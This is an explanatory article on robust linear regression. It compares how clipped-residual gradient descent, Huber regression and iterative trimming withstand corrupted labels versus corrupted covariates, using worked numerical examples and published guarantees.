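# Label corruption and covariate corruption in robust regression: why clipped gradients withstand one and not the other

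## What is robust regression, and what can an attacker change?

Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements. A valuer might use it to predict the price of a flat from its floor area, age and distance to the station. Robust regression tries to find the right weights when some of the records are wrong, whether by accident or on purpose. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give the example of a length of 6.31 accidentally written down as 63.1, which raises the average of five measurements from 6.29 to 17.65. Deliberate corruption is called data poisoning. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, list it alongside natural outliers in biological datasets as a reason for the renewed interest in the field.

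### The model and its gradient

Each record, or data point, consists of a vector x of d measurements, called the covariate (or the features), and a number y, called the label (or the response). The linear model is

y = x·w* + z,

where w* is an unknown vector of d weights, the true parameter, and z is noise with mean zero and variance σ² that has no correlation with x. From n such points the analyst wants an estimate ŵ close to w*. Least squares chooses the w that minimises the average of ½(x·w − y)². The quantity in the brackets, prediction minus label, is the residual.

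This minimum has an explicit formula, but computing it means building and inverting a d × d matrix, which is slow when d runs to thousands. Gradient descent is cheaper. It starts from some guess, often zero, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. By the chain rule, the derivative of ½r² is r times the derivative of r, and the derivative of x·w − y with respect to w is x. One data point therefore contributes the gradient

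g(w) = x (x·w − y),

and a step of size η replaces w by w − η ḡ(w), where ḡ is the average of the n per-sample gradients.

Nearly everything about the two kinds of attack follows from the form of this expression, a covariate vector times a scalar residual. The covariate determines the line along which a data point pulls the estimate, and the residual determines the pull's strength and its direction along that line. The label enters only through the residual, so an attacker who can alter only labels can strengthen, weaken or reverse each point's pull but cannot change its line. Altering covariates lets an attacker change the line as well.

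On uncorrupted data, substituting the model for y gives the gradient g(w) = x (x·(w − w*) − z). The noise z averages out, so the mean gradient is Σ(w − w*), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the covariates (assumed here to have mean zero). A small step against this mean gradient moves w towards w*.

### One bad point in five

A toy dataset shows how little corruption it takes to distort a least-squares fit. The model has one covariate and no intercept, and the five points have x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 with labels y equal to x, so the true slope is 1. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which here is 10/10 = 1. The table shows the result of corrupting the last point, (2, 2), in different ways.

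| Last point | Fitted slope | Size of residual at the last point | Largest residual among the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), honest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −8), label changed | −1 | 6 | 4 |
| (20, 2), covariate changed | 0.11 | 0.27 | 1.77 |
| (20, −20), both changed | −0.97 | 0.59 | 3.94 |

Changing a label by Δy moves the slope by xΔy divided by the sum of squares, which for the second row is 2 × (−10)/10 = −2. The damage grows with the size of the change, and the corruption is visible because the false point lies further from the fitted line than any other. *Statistically Significant Linear Regression Coefficients Solely Driven By Outliers In Finite-sample Inference* (2025) gives a similar approximate rule, in which the shift in the slope depends on the size of the point's residual and its leverage, a measure of how unusual its covariate is.

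In the third row, the label is correct but the covariate has an extra zero. The fitted line becomes almost flat and passes close to the corrupted point, because squared loss heavily penalizes missing a distant point. The clean points have the larger residuals. When both the label and the covariate are corrupted, the slope changes sign, and the corrupted point still fits better than every clean point except the one at the origin.

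Rousseeuw and Hubert give an example from real data, plotting light intensity against surface temperature on logarithmic scales for the 47 stars of the cluster CYG OB1. Most of the stars lie along a band that slopes upwards, but four giant stars with unusual temperatures tip the least-squares line until it slopes downwards. The giants' residuals are no larger than those of some ordinary stars. The measurements of the giants are correct, but these stars belong to a different population. Rousseeuw and Hubert call a point with an ordinary covariate and a large residual a vertical outlier, and any point with an unusual covariate a leverage point. An attacker who can change covariates would naturally create leverage points.

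### Four attackers

How much harm an attacker can do depends on what they see before acting, whether they choose which points to corrupt, and which fields they can overwrite. In each case below, ε is the corrupted fraction of the data, and the attacker targets the film site.

The mildest form of corruption is oblivious label corruption, in which the errors in the labels are independent of the covariates. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025) write the label as x·w* plus an error drawn independently of x in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*. They note that this model is standard in face recognition and in image inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a picture. On the film site, this would be a software fault that adds a random amount to one stored score in a hundred, regardless of the film or user. Good estimates are possible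 even when most of the labels have such errors.

Label corruption without the qualifier means a more hostile attack, in which the attacker inspects all the data, picks a fraction ε of the points and replaces their labels with any values, leaving the covariates unchanged. *Near Optimal Private and Robust Linear Regression* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015), where the attacker sees even the noise in each label before deciding which labels to change and by how much. A fraudster who studies the site's records and then pays selected account holders to change their scores comes close to this attacker. Only the scores are false, since the users and films are real.

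In Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, false points can have arbitrary covariates as well as arbitrary labels. Each point comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary joint distribution Q over covariates and labels with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. The attacker chooses Q without seeing the honest sample and can only add to it. For example, a bot farm might add invented users with invented tastes to the stream of new sign-ups. Its operator may know what a typical user looks like but cannot read the database or delete from it.

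An employee with write access can do both. Covariate corruption here means full replacement, in which the attacker inspects the whole sample, removes up to εn points of their choice and puts arbitrary ones in their place. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes this attacker as stronger than Huber's because they see the sample first and can remove points as well as add them. On the film site, the employee could find the most informative one per cent of the records, delete them, and insert wholly fabricated ones.

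Full replacement has several names. Diakonikolas and Kane call it the strong contamination model, and *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) uses the term adaptive adversary. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022) call it sample corruption in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, and define it alongside label corruption, which differs only in that the attacker replaces yᵢ instead of the pair (xᵢ, yᵢ). There are also intermediate models, such as one listed in *RobustLDS* (2026), where the attacker must choose which points to corrupt without seeing the data but may look at everything before choosing their new values.

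The attackers broadly get stronger from the software fault to the employee, but a later one cannot always do everything an earlier one can. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares seven contamination models and finds that label corruption and Huber contamination can be incomparable, meaning that each allows something the other does not. If the corruption rate may vary with the covariate and need only average ε, a label attacker can falsify every score in one small region of the covariate space. Huber's attacker must leave a 1 − ε share of the honest density everywhere, so it cannot do this, but it can invent covariates, which a label attacker cannot change. An attacker with full replacement can do what either of them can, apart from chance variation in the number of bad points. The models also differ in the smallest error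 that any method can guarantee.

*Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that separates the power to choose which points to corrupt from the power to change covariates. Suppose that the only covariate is 0 for 99% of the points and 1 for the other 1%, that there is no noise, and that w* is either R or −R. Points with x = 0 have label 0 in either case, so only the remaining 1% give information about w*. An attacker with ε = 0.01 who chooses the points can falsify all of those labels, and then nobody can tell R from −R. If the points are picked at random instead, the attacker can change only about 1% of the informative labels, and the rest reveal w*. But if the attacker can also change the covariates of the randomly picked points, it can turn zeros into ones and give them labels of the wrong sign. This creates about as many false points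 with x = 1 as there are true ones, so R and −R again can't be told apart. The example depends on almost all the covariates being uninformative, which is why so much of the theory assumes covariates that spread evenly over all directions.

### Clipping and trimming

The simplest defences work on the gradient and limit what a single point can contribute. Residual clipping caps the scalar factor. With a threshold θ it replaces the residual r by

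clip_θ(r) = r · min(1, θ/|r|),

so that the point contributes x · clip_θ(x·w − y). A residual of 50 under a threshold of 3 becomes 3, and one of −2 stays as it is.

Norm clipping caps the length of the whole vector. With a threshold C it replaces g = x(x·w − y) by

g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

Training with differential privacy, a guarantee that no single record can noticeably sway the output, usually caps the length of the whole gradient g at C. Liu and colleagues point out that this does not bound the residual. The length of g is ‖x‖ times the size of the residual, so a point with a very short covariate can have a huge residual and still stay within the cap. With C = 10 and ‖x‖ = 0.1, a residual of 100 is not clipped. Their algorithm therefore clips the two factors separately, the covariate to length Θ and the residual to size θ, which bounds each contribution by Θθ. They set Θ high enough to leave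 uncorrupted covariates unchanged, and they clip covariates only for privacy, since their attacker changes only labels.

Trimming is blunter and throws the suspicious points away. In its ideal form it looks for the parameter and the subset that fit each other best:

minimise, over w and over sets S of (1 − ε)n points, the sum over i in S of (xᵢ·w − yᵢ)².

For a given w, the best S is the set of points with the smallest residuals. Rousseeuw's least trimmed squares estimator has this form, and the user chooses how many points to keep. Searching all subsets is infeasible for large n, so practical versions repeatedly compute the residuals at the current w, keep the points with the (1 − ε)n smallest, and update w using only those points. In one variant by Bhatia and colleagues, the update is a single gradient step, which makes trimming directly comparable with clipping. A clipped point with a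 very large residual still contributes θx, while a trimmed one contributes nothing. Bhatia and colleagues trace the idea of trimming to Legendre, who in 1805 advised rejecting equations whose errors looked too large to be admissible. Dropping the largest residual removes the corrupted point in the second row of the table above, but removes a clean point in the last row.

### Measuring the error, and a running example

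There are two common ways to say how far an estimate has missed. The Euclidean error e = ‖ŵ − w*‖ treats all the weights alike. The covariance-weighted error is

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ = √((ŵ − w*)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w*)),

and it measures the harm to predictions. For a fresh covariate x with mean zero and covariance Σ, the average of (x·ŵ − x·w*)² is exactly the square of this quantity, as Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026), in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, note. The weighted error does not change if somebody converts a measurement from metres to millimetres and rescales its weight to match, whereas the Euclidean error does. When Σ is the identity matrix the two agree.

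They agree in the setting used in the calculations from here on. The honest covariates are standard Gaussian, so each of the d = 10,000 coordinates is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The corrupted fraction is ε = 0.01. The sample is large enough for averages over honest points to equal their expectations, so any remaining error comes from the attacker or the defence. Without an attacker, the sampling error of least squares is about σ√(d/n), which is 0.01σ for n = 100 million points.

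Unlike in two or three dimensions, Gaussian vectors in high dimensions nearly all have about the same length. The squared length of a covariate is a sum of 10,000 squared standard normals, with mean 10,000 and standard deviation about 141, so practically every honest covariate has a length within a few units of 100. Practically none are very short, which closes the gap that Liu and colleagues found in norm clipping. But a covariate's component x·u along any unit vector u fixed in advance is a standard normal variable, so its size is only about 1.

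The honest gradients show the same contrast. At a parameter w with error e, the residual of an honest point is normal with variance e² + σ². For e = σ = 1 its typical size is about 1.4, so a typical per-sample gradient has length around 140. The average of those gradients is w − w*, which has length 1, because the covariates point in all directions and the gradients almost entirely cancel. This average is the correction that gradient descent needs, so a single step on clean data with η = 1 lands on w*.

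## Why does clipping the residual protect against corrupted labels?

On clean data, gradients about 140 long average out to a correction of length 1. Suppose an attacker rewrites 1% of the labels at the same parameter, with e = σ = 1, and clipping caps every residual at θ = 6. A corrupted point can still contribute 6 times its covariate, a vector about 600 long. If all these vectors pointed the same way, they would shift the average gradient by 0.01 × 600 = 6, six times the correction. The cap works only because a label attacker cannot change the covariates, which point in all directions.

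Liu, Jain and colleagues proved this observation in *Label Robust and Differentially Private Linear Regression*, the conference version of *Near Optimal Private and Robust Linear Regression*. Their algorithm also adds random noise to every step for privacy, but its robustness does not depend on that noise.

### One step, taken apart

The algorithm is gradient descent with clipped residuals, started at w = 0. Write g for a point's raw gradient and g̃ for its clipped one. Let G be the set of points that the attacker left alone and B the set of εn points with false labels. Substituting the linear model for the labels in G gives the new error vector:

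w_new − w* = (I − ηH)(w − w*) + ηN + ηL − ηA,

where

- H is 1/n times the sum of xxᵀ over G,
- N is 1/n times the sum of xz over G,
- L is 1/n times the sum of g − g̃ over G,
- A is 1/n times the sum of g̃ over B.

The matrix H is nearly the covariance matrix Σ, so multiplying by I − ηH shrinks the old error. This contraction makes gradient descent work. N is sampling noise, which would vanish in an infinite clean sample. L is the bias introduced by clipping, equal to the part removed from the gradients of clean samples. A is the attacker's contribution.

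By choosing which points to corrupt, the attacker also chooses which points remain in G, and could, for example, remove those whose noise cancelled the noise in the rest. Which honest points get clipped depends on the current w, which depends on all the data. These subsets therefore can't be treated as random samples, and the proof needs a property that holds for every small subset at once.

### Resilience

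That property is resilience, defined by Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant in *Resilience* (2017). A set of vectors with mean μ is resilient with parameters ρ and α if every subset containing at least a 1 − α share of the vectors has a mean within ρ of μ. For a large standard normal sample and α = 0.01, the worst deletion removes the largest 1% of the values and lowers the mean by only 0.027. A sample in which one value in 200 equals 1,000 is far less resilient, because deleting those values moves the mean by 5.

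Regression needs the same stability for several averages. Liu and colleagues take their definition of resilience from *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions* (2021). For a direction v, let s = √(vᵀΣv) be the standard deviation of the covariates along v. A clean dataset is resilient if, for every v and every subset T of at least (1 − α)n points, the averages in the table, taken over T, are within the stated distance of their ideal values.

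| Average over T of | Ideal value | Allowed deviation | Size of ρ for light-tailed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| v·x | 0 | ρ₄ s | α√log(1/α) |
| (v·x)² | s² | ρ₂ s² | α log(1/α) |
| (v·x)z | 0 | ρ₁ s σ | α log(1/α) |
| z² | σ² | ρ₃ σ² | α log(1/α) |

The last column omits constants and applies to sub-Gaussian data, whose tails in every direction are about as thin as a normal distribution's. The row for (v·x)² shows that H stays close to Σ whichever points the attacker removes, and the row for (v·x)z gives similar control over the sampling noise N. The row for z² matters when the algorithm estimates its threshold.

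Random data have this property with high probability once n exceeds a constant times d/α². In the running example, with d = 10,000 and α = 0.01, d/α² is 100 million. The required sample size depends on d because the inequalities must hold in every direction at once, including directions the attacker picks after seeing the sample. Once the sample is large enough, the size of the deviations no longer depends on d.

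Resilience concerns the averages of large subsets, but the attacker's set B is small. A lemma in *Resilience* extends the bound to small subsets. The sum over a small subset equals the sum over the whole set minus the sum over the remaining points. If the small subset holds at most αn points, both larger sets have averages close to the ideal value. Therefore no αn covariates, however chosen, can contribute more than about 2ρ₄s to the overall average along v. The average within the small subset may be large, but the subset holds few enough points to keep its contribution within this bound.

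### What the attacker can add

Under label corruption every covariate in B is honest. Along a unit vector v, the attacker's term A is therefore

(1/n) × the sum over B of c (v·x), with |c| ≤ θ,

where c is the clipped residual. The attacker controls c completely by choosing the label and has no control over v·x beyond choosing which points to corrupt. The largest total comes from setting every c to θ or −θ, with a sign that matches v·x. The points where v·x is positive and those where it is negative then form two small subsets of honest covariates, and resilience limits the contribution of each. For covariates with the identity as covariance, the result is

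length of A ≤ constant × θ × ε√log(1/ε).

The bound does not contain d. It would also hold for labels of a million or a billion, because clipping would reduce the residual to θ in either case.

For Gaussian covariates, the attacker's best choice is the 1% of points with the largest |v·x|. These lie beyond 2.58 standard deviations, and their average |v·x| is 2.89. They contribute 0.01 × 2.89 × θ, or about 0.029θ, in any direction v. If vectors of the same length all pointed along v, they would contribute 0.01 × 100 × θ = θ, about 35 times as much. Liu and colleagues note that their bound no longer holds if the attacker can point the corrupted covariates in the same direction.

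A similar argument covers the bias from clipping honest points. A clipped honest point contributes its own covariate times θ or −θ, which is the same form as a corrupted point's contribution, so the proof counts the two together. The proof also needs a separate bound on the raw gradients that clipping replaced. The rows for (v·x)² and (v·x)z give this bound, provided that θ is high enough to clip no more than a fraction α of the honest points. With Gaussian data, clipping multiplies the average honest gradient by the probability that an honest residual is smaller than θ in magnitude, which is at least 99.7% when θ = 3(e + σ).

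### The threshold has to follow the error

The attacker's bias is proportional to θ, and θ has to exceed most honest residuals. These have standard deviation √(e² + σ²), so a good threshold is large while w is far from w* and small once w is close. With θ = 3(e + σ), η = 1 and 1% of labels false, the attacker can leave an error after each step of at most about

0.029 × 3(e + σ) = 0.087(e + σ).

The table follows this recursion from a starting error of 10σ.

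| Step | Error before | Threshold θ | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10σ | 33σ | 0.95σ |
| 2 | 0.95σ | 5.9σ | 0.17σ |
| 3 | 0.17σ | 3.5σ | 0.101σ |
| 4 | 0.101σ | 3.3σ | 0.096σ |

The error e settles near 0.095σ, where e = 0.087(e + σ). This calculation is idealised because it treats averages as exact and ignores the honest gradients lost when the attacker overwrites their labels. An attacker who considered those lost gradients when choosing points would do somewhat more damage, though of the same order.

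By the same calculation, the remaining error would be about 0.011σ with 0.1% of labels false and about 1.6σ with 10% false. At about 19%, the recursion no longer converges, because the new bias is at least as large as the error it replaces. The proof likewise covers only corruption rates below a small constant.

If the threshold stayed at its initial 33σ instead of shrinking, the error would level off at 0.95σ, ten times the level that the adaptive threshold reaches. Fixing θ at 3σ avoids this but slows the descent. When w is far away, the clipped honest gradients average to a vector of length at most about 0.8θ, or 2.4σ, so covering 1,000σ takes more than 400 steps. The adaptive threshold would bring the error below 90σ in the first step. *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (2023) reports the same trade-off in experiments on corrupted data. Constant thresholds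 were robust in linear regression but converged slowly, and they needed tuning to reach good final precision. A threshold that adapted to the observed gradients was both fast and precise.

The algorithm cannot compute 3(e + σ) because it knows neither w* nor σ. It can compute squared residuals, whose average over honest points is e² + σ² (with e replaced by the covariance-weighted error when Σ is not the identity). But an attacker can easily inflate the plain average. If e = σ = 1 and the attacker gives 1% of the points a residual of 1,000, the average jumps from 2 to about 10,000. The threshold would then grow by a factor of about 70, and so would the bias the attacker could introduce.

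Liu and colleagues therefore use a trimmed average. They reserve a third of the data for this purpose and divide it into groups. Within each group, they discard the largest tenth of the squared residuals, add up the rest and divide by the size of the whole group. The algorithm then counts how many of these averages fall in each of the intervals 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, and takes the lower end of the interval with the most as its estimate. It uses these counts mainly for privacy. They prove that the estimate is within a factor of 4 of e² + σ². To set the threshold for the next step, the algorithm multiplies the square root of this estimate by a constant that grows with √log(1/α).

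A factor of 4 error in the estimate becomes only a factor of 2 in the threshold, and most of the inaccuracy is harmless. Discarding the top tenth of squared Gaussian residuals lowers their average to 0.56 of its true value even without an attacker. An attacker who controls 1% of the labels can move this fraction only between about 0.53 and 0.59, because any residual large enough to matter is discarded.

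### Why clipping the whole gradient is weaker

Norm clipping caps the length of each point's whole gradient at C, which is equivalent to clipping each residual at its own threshold of C/‖x‖ rather than sharing one threshold across all points. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) identifies the clipped gradient of the squared loss as the gradient of a Huber loss, which is quadratic for residuals up to C/‖x‖ in size and linear beyond that. *When Momentum Helps Polyak–Ruppert Averaging* (2026) describes the same loss as having a "design-dependent threshold".

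Liu and colleagues warn that a label attacker can exploit this by picking points near the origin and giving them enormous residuals. The proof then fails because it needs a single bound on the scalar c that holds for all corrupted points.

The harm depends on which way the short covariates point. In the running example, practically every covariate has a length near 100, so C/‖x‖ is almost the same for every point. In two dimensions, short covariates exist but point in all directions, so the loss is modest. The loss can be large when many of them share a direction. Suppose that 1% of the users of a film site have all rated the same single film and no others, so that their covariates lie along one axis u with length 0.1, half of them positive and half negative. All other covariates are as before, and the site clips gradients to length 100θ. The attacker leaves the covariates honest and changes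 the labels of this 1% so that each point contributes 100θ along u. Together they shift the average by θ, which is 3(e + σ), and the error grows at every step. Under residual clipping, each of these points contributes only 0.1θ, and together they shift the average by 0.001θ.

What is clipped also matters in classification. Menon (2020), in *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, examined the intuition that clipping helps because it keeps training from relying too much on any single sample. According to the summary in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024), clipping the gradient with respect to a model's parameters does not effectively counteract noisy labels. In a linear classifier, this amounts to clipping the gradient with respect to the raw scores, and outliers keep their influence. The proposed remedy is to clip the gradient with respect to the predicted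 probabilities, which gives small gradients to the points that the model fits worst.

### The guarantee

The robustness theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes that the uncorrupted points are independent draws from the linear model. The covariates have mean zero, a covariance matrix Σ with no zero-variance direction, and sub-Gaussian tails. The noise has mean zero, variance σ² and sub-Gaussian tails, and may depend on x as long as the two are uncorrelated. The attacker sees everything, then changes any εn labels, where ε is below a small constant. The analyst must supply a tail parameter and an upper bound on ε, but does not need to know Σ, σ or w*.

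Let α be a target accuracy no smaller than ε. With about d/α² samples, plus a further number to pay for privacy, the algorithm returns an estimate whose squared covariance-weighted error is on average of order σ²α², up to logarithms. Setting α = ε gives

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ of order σε, up to logarithmic factors.

The attacker's term is of order θ ε√log(1/ε), and θ is of order (e + σ)√log(1/ε). Substituting for θ gives a bias of order ε log(1/ε)(e + σ), where each bound contributes one factor of √log(1/ε). By a proven lower bound, no method can beat a constant times σε against this attacker, so only logarithmic factors can still be improved.

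The error is harder to bound when the covariates vary much more in some directions than in others. Let κ be the condition number, the ratio of the largest variance along any direction to the smallest. A step size small enough for the high-variance directions makes slow progress in the low-variance ones, so each step may multiply the error by only 1 − 1/κ. If every step also adds a bias of order εσ, a straightforward calculation allows for about κ of these biases to accumulate, which gives a final error bound of order κεσ. With κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, that bound is of order σ, which is too large for the guarantee to be of much use.

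The proof avoids this by tracking each bias through the later steps. A bias lasts longest in the low-variance directions, which count least in the weighted error. Measured by that error, a bias introduced i steps ago is at most 1/(i + 1) of its original bound. These fractions add up slowly (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 is about 5.2), so the factor κ becomes roughly log κ. The error may rise in some individual steps, so the proof compares blocks of κ steps. It shows that the worst expected squared error in each block is at most half that of the previous block, until the error reaches its final level.

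The theorem's result depends on the tails of the noise. If the noise has bounded moments only up to some order k ≥ 4, very large errors are more common. The deviation ρ₁ then rises to order α^(1−1/k), provided the noise is independent of the covariates. For k = 4 and α = 0.01 this is about 0.03, compared with 0.01 for α itself. The deviation is larger because the attacker has more extreme points to choose from when the honest data have heavier tails.

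### Experiments with false labels

In their main robustness experiment, Liu and colleagues generated 10 million points in 10 dimensions with σ = 1. They drew w* at random from the unit sphere, the covariates from a Gaussian, rescaled to length 1, and the noise uniformly from [−σ, σ]. They then picked a fraction of the points at random and set their labels to 1,000. The baselines were ordinary least squares, stochastic gradient descent and two private regression methods, one of which clips whole gradients at an adaptive threshold. The algorithm handled the corruption well, but none of the baselines did, and Liu and colleagues note that larger false labels would make the baselines arbitrarily bad.

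This experiment is a mild test of the theorem because the points are random, whereas the attacker in the proof picks the most damaging ones. After clipping, the false labels contribute vectors of equal length in random directions, which largely cancel. According to the paper, the algorithm's error against this attack goes to zero as n grows. The experiment also doesn't test the advantage of residual clipping over norm clipping, because all the covariates have length 1 and the attacker has no short ones to exploit.

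Clipping has also helped against random label errors outside linear regression. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) studies a training method that estimates gradients from loss values alone. In its experiments, between 0% and 90% of the training examples were randomly mislabelled. The clipped model had higher test accuracy than the unclipped one until half of the labels were wrong, and clipping acted significantly more often on the mislabelled examples than on the others.

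Liu and colleagues built a harder, two-dimensional problem in which the false labels do not stand out. The first covariate is uniform between −1 and 1. The second is 1 or −1 for a fraction ε of the points and close to zero for the rest. The true parameter is either (1, 1) or (1, −1), so the task is to find the sign of the second weight. Only the few points with a large second covariate give much information about that sign, as in the example from Chen and colleagues where 99% of the covariates were zero. An attacker can make data from one parameter look like data from the other by changing about a fraction ε of the labels.

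On 10 million such points, with σ = 0.1, the algorithm no longer converged to the true weights, and its error rose with the corrupted fraction. No other method could have avoided this, because the two cases produce the same data. The construction also pushes the limits of the theorem's assumption about tails, because a fraction ε of the points accounts for most of the second covariate's variance. An attacker who can falsify those points' labels controls nearly all the evidence about one weight, and no threshold on the residuals can recover that evidence.

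## How do Huber regression and trimming handle corrupted labels?

Residual clipping is close to a much older method. Suppose the threshold θ stays fixed instead of following the error. Gradient descent with clipped residuals then minimises the average of the loss

ρ(r) = ½r² if |r| ≤ θ, and θ|r| − ½θ² otherwise,

which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. The derivative of ρ is r for small residuals and θ or −θ for large ones, which is exactly clip_θ(r). The loss is convex, meaning that it has no false minima, so gradient descent with a small enough step size reaches the minimum from any starting point. With the adaptive threshold of Liu and colleagues, every step descends a slightly different Huber loss, which is why their proof has to follow the error itself.

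### Between least squares and the median

A very large θ clips nothing, so Huber regression becomes least squares. As θ shrinks towards zero, clip_θ(r)/θ approaches the sign of r and ρ(r)/θ approaches |r|. Minimising the average of |r| is called least absolute deviations. It is also called median regression, because fitting a single constant this way gives the median of the labels. The gradient then depends on whether each label lies above or below the fitted line, but not on how far away it is.

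The five-point dataset with true slope 1 and one false label, (2, −8), shows the whole range. Setting the sum of the clipped gradients to zero gives 6(w − 1) + 2θ = 0, so the fitted slope is

w = 1 − θ/3, for θ up to 6.

At θ = 6 the estimated slope is −1, the same as with least squares. At θ = 1 it is 0.67, and in the median limit it equals the true slope.

Noise makes a low threshold θ less useful. In the running example, an attacker who controls 1% of the labels can add about 0.029θ to the average gradient. The uncorrupted points contribute an opposing gradient of e times the probability that an uncorrupted residual lies within θ of zero. The table shows the error e at which the two gradients balance, and its last column gives the sampling error on clean data relative to least squares.

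| Threshold θ | Error the attacker can leave | Relative sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.087σ | 1.00 |
| 1.345σ | 0.047σ | 1.03 |
| towards 0 (median regression) | 0.036σ | 1.25 |

Median regression limits an attacker's influence the most, but it needs about 57% more clean points to match the accuracy of least squares. A Huber threshold near 1.345σ gives most of the protection with little loss of accuracy. However, it requires an estimate of σ, and as with any fixed clipping threshold, gradient descent converges slowly when it starts far from the solution.

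### A guarantee for Huber regression

Dalalyan and Thompson (2019), in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator*, proved that Huber regression has nearly the smallest possible error under label corruption. They arrive at Huber's loss by a different route. Give every data point its own correction a to its label, and charge θ per unit of correction. For a residual r, the cheapest choice minimises

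½(r − a)² + θ|a|.

If |r| ≤ θ, the best correction is zero and the minimum of the objective is ½r². Otherwise, the best correction reduces the residual's magnitude to θ, and the minimum is θ|r| − ½θ². These minimum values again give Huber's loss. The penalty on corrections favours solutions with few non-zero corrections, which is appropriate when an attacker can change only a few labels.

Their theorem assumes Gaussian covariates and independent Gaussian noise. It also covers problems with more weights than data points, provided that only s of the weights are non-zero, and for this purpose the estimator adds a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. When all d weights may be non-zero and the covariates have identity covariance, the error is at most a constant times

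σ√(d log(d/δ)/n) + σε log(n/δ),

with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The first term is sampling error, which exists without an attacker, and the second is the price of the false labels. The condition on the attacker is that ε log n stays below a small constant, so the tolerated fraction slowly falls as the dataset grows. Leaving out logarithms, the two terms are equal when εn = √(dn). In the running example that is a million false labels, exactly 1% of the data.

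The best earlier bound for this estimator had √ε in place of ε, which gives 0.1σ instead of 0.01σ when 1% of the labels are false. Earlier proofs bounded the errors in the weights and in the label corrections together. The corrections cannot be accurate, because the attacker has overwritten the honest noise in the false labels, and this alone adds an error of about σ√ε. Dalalyan and Thompson bound the error in the weights separately. Their proof uses a property they call incoherence, which limits how closely any pattern of label changes can match the effect of a change in w. Incoherence has the same role in their proof as resilience has in the analysis of clipping, and Gaussian covariates have it with high probability.

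The theorem is less useful as a guide to tuning. It sets the threshold θ to σ√(8 log(n/δ)), which is about 13.6σ for 100 million points and δ = 0.01. By the calculation behind the table above, an attacker could then cause an error of 0.39σ, more than four times the error with θ = 3σ. Dalalyan and Thompson describe the theorem's constants as too large to be relevant in practice. They also ran a simulation with 1,000 points and 100 weights, shifting up to a quarter of the labels by a fixed amount. The root-mean-square error grew in proportion to ε, as the new bound predicts.

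### Trimming, round by round

The hard-thresholding algorithm of Bhatia and colleagues trims in repeated rounds:

1. Make all n points active.
2. Fit w to the active points by least squares.
3. Compute the residual of every point, active or not.
4. Make the (1 − β)n points with the smallest residuals active, and return to step 2.

The user chooses the trimmed fraction β, which must be at least ε. Step 3 covers the inactive points too, so an uncorrupted point dropped by mistake can become active again.

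Take eight points with x = −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4, true slope 1 and no noise. An attacker changes the label at x = 4 from 4 to −6 and the label at x = 1 from 1 to 2. The algorithm drops two points in each round. The table gives the size of each residual after successive fits.

| Point | First fit (slope 0.35) | Second fit (slope 1.036) | Third fit (slope 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, −4) | **2.60** | 0.14 | 0 |
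| (−3, −3) | 1.95 | 0.11 | 0 |
| (−2, −2) | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0 |
| (1, 2), false | 1.65 | **0.96** | **1** |
| (2, 2) | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 1.95 | 0.11 | 0 |
| (4, −6), false | **7.40** | **10.14** | **10** |

Bold marks the two points that the algorithm drops next. The first fit is so far off that the small false label at x = 1 has a smaller residual than three correct labels, so the algorithm drops the correctly labeled point at x = −4 along with the large false label. Removing the large false label still corrects most of the slope, and in the second fit the small false label has one of the two largest residuals. The algorithm then drops both false labels and restores the point at x = −4, and the third fit is exact.

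Bhatia and colleagues prove that this improvement continues to the end if no small set of points carries too much weight. For covariates with identity covariance, let Λ be the largest share of the total of (v·x)² that any βn points can hold along any direction v, and let λ be the smallest share that any (1 − β)n points can hold. The error of a fit comes entirely from the false labels that are still active. The next active set fits at least as well as the honest points would, so a false label survives only if the error in w hides it. Together these facts show that the total size of the surviving label changes, measured as the root of their sum of squares, shrinks in each round by a factor of at most

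(1 + √2) Λ/λ.

In the running example with β = 0.01, the most extreme 1% of points hold about 8.5% of the squares along any direction. This makes the factor 0.22, so the surviving changes shrink more than fourfold per round. A factor below 1 is sufficient but not necessary, since the eight-point dataset violates this condition by a wide margin.

For Gaussian covariates, the theorem guarantees convergence when β is below 1/65 (about 1.5%), given a number of points proportional to d. The written proof establishes this only for β below 1/190, and the paper attributes the better figure to sharper tail bounds. No algorithm could tolerate corruption of half the labels, because an attacker could make that half fit some other parameter perfectly, and nobody could then tell which half was uncorrupted.

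Solving a least-squares problem in each round is slow when d is large. Besides the variant with single gradient steps, Bhatia and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that takes gradient steps while the active set is changing and solves least squares once it has settled. In a test with 50,000 weights and about 40% of the labels corrupted, the hybrid was more than 20 times as fast as the best available solver for a competing method based on absolute values. The corrupted points in these experiments were random. Trimming became more accurate when the random label errors were larger, because the false labels were easier to recognise.

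### Order σ or order σε?

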